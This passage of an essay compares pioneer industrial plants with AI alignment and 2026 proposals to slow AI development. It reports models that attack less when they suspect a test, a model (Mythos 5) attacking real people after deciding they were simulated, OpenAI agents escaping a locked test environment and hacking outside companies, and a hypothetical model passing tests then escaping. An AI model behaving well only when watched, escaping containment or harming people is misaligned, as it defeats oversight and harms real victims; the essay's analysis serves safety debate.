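| Attacks when it suspects a test | 2% of runs | 2% of runs |
| Suspects a test | 20% of runs | 80% of runs |
| Attack rate that researchers measure | 16.4% | 5.6% |

The measured rate falls by about two thirds even though the newer model is just as dangerous in real use. Researchers could try to exclude runs in which the model mentions a test, but it might suspect one without saying so.

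Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It used the supposed simulation as an excuse. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing is real. This seems right, since the people attacked in July were real.

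Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, is a milder case. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that it posed no significant risk of sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. According to the report, as quoted by Upstox, suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour, generally making it more compliant. Anthropic did not think this effect was hiding any important problem, because it had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and observed its behaviour in pilot use.

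Those last two checks are probably the most useful because they don't rely on fooling the model. The same commenter places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because it might catch a failure before it becomes critical.

If developers keep retraining a model until it passes the same tests, they may end up with one that has merely learned what the tests look like. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog argues that trial and error might be enough to align early human-level systems without any deep theoretical breakthrough, but it admits that using the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them.

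A more careful measurement at X-10 would probably have revealed the xenon, because xenon absorbs neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring. If an AI can recognise tests, running the same test more carefully may only make it easier to recognise. The plant record therefore makes small trials look more trustworthy than they would be for such an AI, even though the plants' own trials often failed.

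### If alignment is only as hard as the steam engine

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard alignment might be, with the steam engine near the easy end. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that the problem is at that end if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, and that he expects them to succeed in that case. Dickens replies in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that people would probably die even then.

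Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698, and others spent decades improving on it. In 1769, after four years' work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. Pumps don't need brakes, so no earlier inventor had had to design them, and Cugnot left them out. He allegedly ran the vehicle into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine building the vehicle in 1765, with the pumps to learn from, when any design mistake would be fatal.

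Dickens's parallel for AI begins with a company that aligns a model slightly too weak to kill everyone. The company learns to detect when the model is faking good behaviour and fixes the causes. The next model is superintelligent, and the same methods fail on it. A little tinkering would fix the problem, but the model passes the tests and escapes before anyone can make the changes. Dickens also fears that a company in a hurry might skip the work altogether. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over, he puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at roughly 10 percent.

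Several commenters think he misreads the graph. One reads it as showing the total effort that safety requires, for example in person-hours, which would already include the difficulty of having only one try. Another thinks Hubinger means a world in which developers don't have to succeed on the first try, because they will train many similar, smaller systems before the decisive one.

That second commenter also objects to the word "likely". The commenter grants that a new and catastrophic problem could appear at any point in a gradual process. But to show that one probably will, Dickens would need evidence that such problems tend to arise at each step forward, even when the last few steps went well. A different commenter, who considers the risk of current plans unacceptable, similarly argues that pointing out ways to fail doesn't establish that failure is more than 50 percent likely.

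The plant record supports part of each side's argument. Cugnot's missing brakes are a typical first-plant fault, simple to fix and outside the part everyone was working on, like Kemper's cooler tubes or Olkiluoto's pumps. Such faults appeared in the majority of the first plants described here, often after successful trials. But the commenter is right that they don't appear equally often at every step. Plants with one new step and familiar materials usually ran well, while those with four new steps and raw solids usually didn't. Dickens's vehicle had to add at least steering and brakes to the pump, so his conclusion depends on superintelligence being a similarly large departure from the model before it.

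### Which versions of the claim the plants support

The record supports a fairly modest version of Yudkowsky's claim. Competent, strongly motivated people who have tested a technology at small scale still often meet unexpected faults at full scale, and they tend to overrate their readiness. These problems were most common where theory was weak, as in plants that processed solids. Researchers understand the inside of an AI model less well than engineers understood wet lignite, one of those solids.

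The plant record gives less support to a stronger version of the claim. Yudkowsky writes in *Irretrievability* that problems like alignment have never "been done correctly on the first outing", and that the first dozen ideas usually fail under load. As a general rule about new technology, this is too pessimistic. Twenty-one of RAND's 43 plants reached 85 percent of capacity within a year. Only nine of the 43 had no new steps, so at least 12 of the 34 with new steps reached that level. The record also counts against the idea that nobody can tell in advance which first attempts are risky, since a count of new steps and missing data identified most of the poor performers.

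Yudkowsky reasonably argues that serious engineers succeed largely because they attempt only what already looks feasible. An aerospace engineer asked for a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because no good theory of such a virus exists. RAND's sample had been filtered in a similar way, since owners had dropped many projects before construction. Nobody has screened superintelligence like this, so the plants' success rate may overstate the odds of aligning it.

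The plant record provides no evidence about the rest of the claim. No plant could have prevented people from building another, or passed a trial by recognising that it was being tested. RAND's 51 percent is a rate of disappointing output, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that the first critical attempt at alignment will fail.

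## What plant experience suggests about the pace of AI development

Most of the practices that worked for plants take time. In the second half of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to slow AI development, and parts of their proposals resemble Merrow's advice to plant owners.

### Plant practices in AI development

The evidence is strongest for changing few things at once, because each new step lowered output in both RAND's sample and Merrow's later one. An AI developer could change only the training data for one model and only the training method for the next. If a model then misbehaved, the developer would have a good idea why. But it would get one improvement per model instead of several, and a competitor that combined all the improvements in one model would pull ahead.

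Merrow and colleagues listed running the first unit before designing the next as one of the conditions for improvement in follow-on plants. For AI, this would mean deploying a new model under safeguards and studying its behavior before deciding how to train its successor. Finishing the training run wouldn't be enough, just as finishing the design of a pioneer plant told its owners little about whether the plant would run.

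Spare capacity is harder to apply to AI. A developer could give a model fewer permissions than its test results seem to justify, or monitor it more closely than seems necessary. But nobody seems to have found an alignment measure that, like Hanford's extra fuel, could make up for many kinds of fault at once.

Outside forecasts help only if someone acts on them. *Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015) examined six US Air Force programmes with enormous cost overruns. Many had adopted optimistic estimates even though more realistic independent ones were available. The researchers chose the six for their overruns, so the study can't measure how often optimistic estimates lead to overruns. They recommended developing weapons in smaller increments unless the need was urgent.

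Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organisations will check its safety practices and report incidents, with about the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. The Air Force programmes suggest that somebody with authority also has to listen to the evaluators.

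These evaluators could also help keep records of failures, which many chemical firms did badly. A speaker at a discussion covered by IT Brief UK compared incident reporting for AI with aviation, where organisations log minor failures and near misses so that others can learn from them. A good log would also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, because a log of failures alone would have the same weakness as a list of famous plant disasters.

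### What Byrnes thinks is missing

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI safety researchers should adopt the best practices of other engineering fields. He wanted hundreds of pages of specifications, with acceptable error rates for particular behaviours. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, explains why he disagrees. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a capable person can.)

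His former colleagues built devices that had to work in places like the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device should do and in what conditions, and they had models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They designed tests to produce many measurements, which told them much more than a simple pass would have, because comparing the measurements with the predictions could reveal something the models had left out.

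One of those devices, a component of the Parker Solar Probe, worked the first time in conditions that nobody could fully reproduce on Earth. It shows that first attempts can succeed, but its builders understood it far better than anyone understands an AI model.

Byrnes thinks nobody could write such a specification for AGI. A sensor has to report one quantity at set intervals with limited noise, but an AGI's owner might want it to build an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI would be valuable because it could likewise find things to do that its owner hadn't thought of.

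Byrnes argues that it would not be enough to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. A clever AI would find loopholes in any list that it followed to the letter. If it followed the spirit of the list, a single entry telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow the spirit of a list.

He still considers the engineering practices the minimum needed, because an AGI's first real opportunity to entrench its power will be like the probe's arrival at the sun, with no second try. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and admits he doesn't know how to write one. He also doubts that AI companies have the time or the culture for this kind of work.

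Commenters under the essay are more hopeful about partial measures. One points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots and keep extending them. Another suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting one kind of hack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compares the second proposal to engineering a car for a dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. A 99.99 percent success rate on the track may drop to 10 percent or zero on the road.

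A third suggests specifying dangerous states instead of every action, as some safety engineers do for industrial plants. For example, if lightning could destroy a machine, they treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent. This is more promising than listing forbidden acts, but it still depends on knowing which states are dangerous. The RBMK's chief designer proposed limits of this kind in 1983, and they would have been too loose.

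Redundancy has a similar weakness. One commenter imagines a data centre where 99.9 percent of the AIs are aligned, and suggests building a reliable system from them, as institutions do with unreliable people. If faults were independent, the chance that three AIs were all misaligned would be one in a billion. But copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set by training), so their faults would hardly be independent.

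An AI company can follow most of the plant practices without a specification or any theory of alignment. It can limit changes, wait for results, invite outsiders in and record its failures. It does need theory to judge how much safety margin is enough and whether good results so far will hold for a much more powerful model.

### The 2026 proposals

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

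A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He argues that it will be too late if people don't lay the groundwork in advance. The RBMK's history supports his argument, because engineers wanted a faster shutdown system in the 1970s but got one only after Chernobyl.

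In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on speed.

Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

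Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days on its own. It also postponed training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that extra time is useful, although the count doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

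On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They say they want to keep building smarter AI while preserving human control.

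Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, took it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI's proposal is closer in form to Merrow's advice, because progress would depend on evidence rather than a date. Amodei's is more definite. It would make sense to combine them, so that the company waited for a minimum period and then moved on only when it could show that the new model was working as intended.

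### How a 90-day wait compares with plant start-ups

Many plant faults took longer than 90 days to appear. Start-up alone lasted seven months on average in RAND's sample. The faults below are hand-picked, but they show how much the time before a fault appears can vary.

| Plant | Problem | Time from start or last change |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford B | Xenon | About a day |
| Olkiluoto 3 | Loose metal in a reheater | About 2 months |
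| Oppau | Explosion of the spray-dried fertiliser | Nearly 4 months |
| Olkiluoto 3 | Cracked pumps | About 7 months |
| Leningrad 1 | Destroyed fuel channel | About 2 years |

A 14-day wait would have been long enough only for the xenon, and a 90-day wait would have added the reheater.

The time scales may not be comparable, though. A plant gains one day of operating experience per day, while a company that runs 10,000 copies of a model gains about 27 years' worth in the same day. Many plant faults also develop at a fixed physical rate, because they depend on how quickly metal cracks or fuel burns up. A model's weights don't wear out, so its developers can find common faults in hours if they create the right conditions.

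But some AI faults may take calendar time to appear. A model that runs a business for a year will meet situations that a thousand copies working for nine hours each will not. Investigations also take time. AISI noticed Mythos 5's attacks in July and was still publishing findings about them in October, and Anthropic took about seven months to identify one of its own incidents. However, a model that knew about the waiting period might behave well until the period ended.

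The wait also differs from Merrow's advice in that it would stop a company only from using its newest model to improve the next one. The company's staff and older models could continue designing the successor. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the older ones. During a wait of *W* days, the company still does as much work as it would have done in *W/s* days with the new model, so it loses only *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

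| Speed-up from the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | In a 60-day wait | In a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times | 13 | 54 | 81 |

The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model would speed up research most, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. When the speed-up is modest, the rule causes very little delay. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. That figure covers all the help from AI, so the gain from any single new model is presumably smaller, and Anthropic's 14-day wait probably sets it back by less than a week.

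Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar complaint. Even if an AI that nobody could stop were six model generations away, and all work halted during each wait, waiting 14 days per generation would delay it by only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, 90-day waits would delay it by about a year and a half. He compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

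### Regulatory capture, delay and competition

Others think even these proposals go too far. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar and still advises him, has accused AI companies of regulatory capture, meaning they want to shape the rules for their own benefit. He also says the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. He would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

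Sacks has a point that the companies are free to act, and Anthropic's own delay shows that a company can slow down alone. Altman and Brockman reply that without shared rules, careful companies fall behind. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted only 14 days for Anthropic, so competition evidently limits what he will do alone. The waiting period looks poorly suited to regulatory capture, because it would mainly restrict the companies with the most capable models. The charge of capture is more plausible for auditing and paperwork, which large companies can afford more easily.

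Liability would give companies a reason to prevent ordinary failures, because they would expect to pay for the damage. But Yudkowsky worries about a failure that kills everyone, and liability would add no deterrent against that because nobody would be left to sue.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. He agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry, especially the leading company, regulate itself. He was responding to the September essay. The November plan partly addresses his objection by giving powers to a government agency, and Amodei says any federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

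Delaying AI would do harm if it is as useful as its developers expect. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point 90 days later would mean about 1.5 million more deaths.

That is an enormous number, but only about 0.02 percent of everyone alive. A delay that lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.02 percentage points would therefore save as many lives on average. The waiting period also wouldn't stop doctors from using the new model immediately. But the argument for delay fails if companies don't use the time to make AI safer.

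Competition is probably the most serious obstacle to slowing down. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing, yet each gains by racing whatever the other does. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Plant owners skipped pilot plants under similar competitive pressure.

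The same problem arises between countries. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His September plan called for safety talks with China and continued limits on exports to it. The US and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may spread lessons but won't slow development.

The proposals also need political support they don't yet have. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and sees this as a chance to keep the rules modest.

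### Whether perplexity is a good yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing agreed limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI measures the loss on private code kept out of its training data. This loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37 to 47 percent.

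Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures of intelligence. He quotes someone at METR who thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubts that loss can be the basis for a limit. Each company tests its models on its own code, so their losses aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

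Kaplan also warns that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier. A cap might therefore slow progress by about half at most, though Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

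Pachocki's proposal partly accounts for these objections, because it would combine loss with other measurements and base the first limit on how well people can monitor AI. He was still pressing for an agreement in early December, when he told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point."

The plant record suggests adding a measure of novelty to any limit on loss, since new steps, rather than size, predicted a plant's output. Similarly, two models with the same loss could carry very different risks if one used familiar training methods and the other combined four new ones. A company that reached a limit on loss might add new methods at later stages, which would make its next model more novel even though its loss had not changed.
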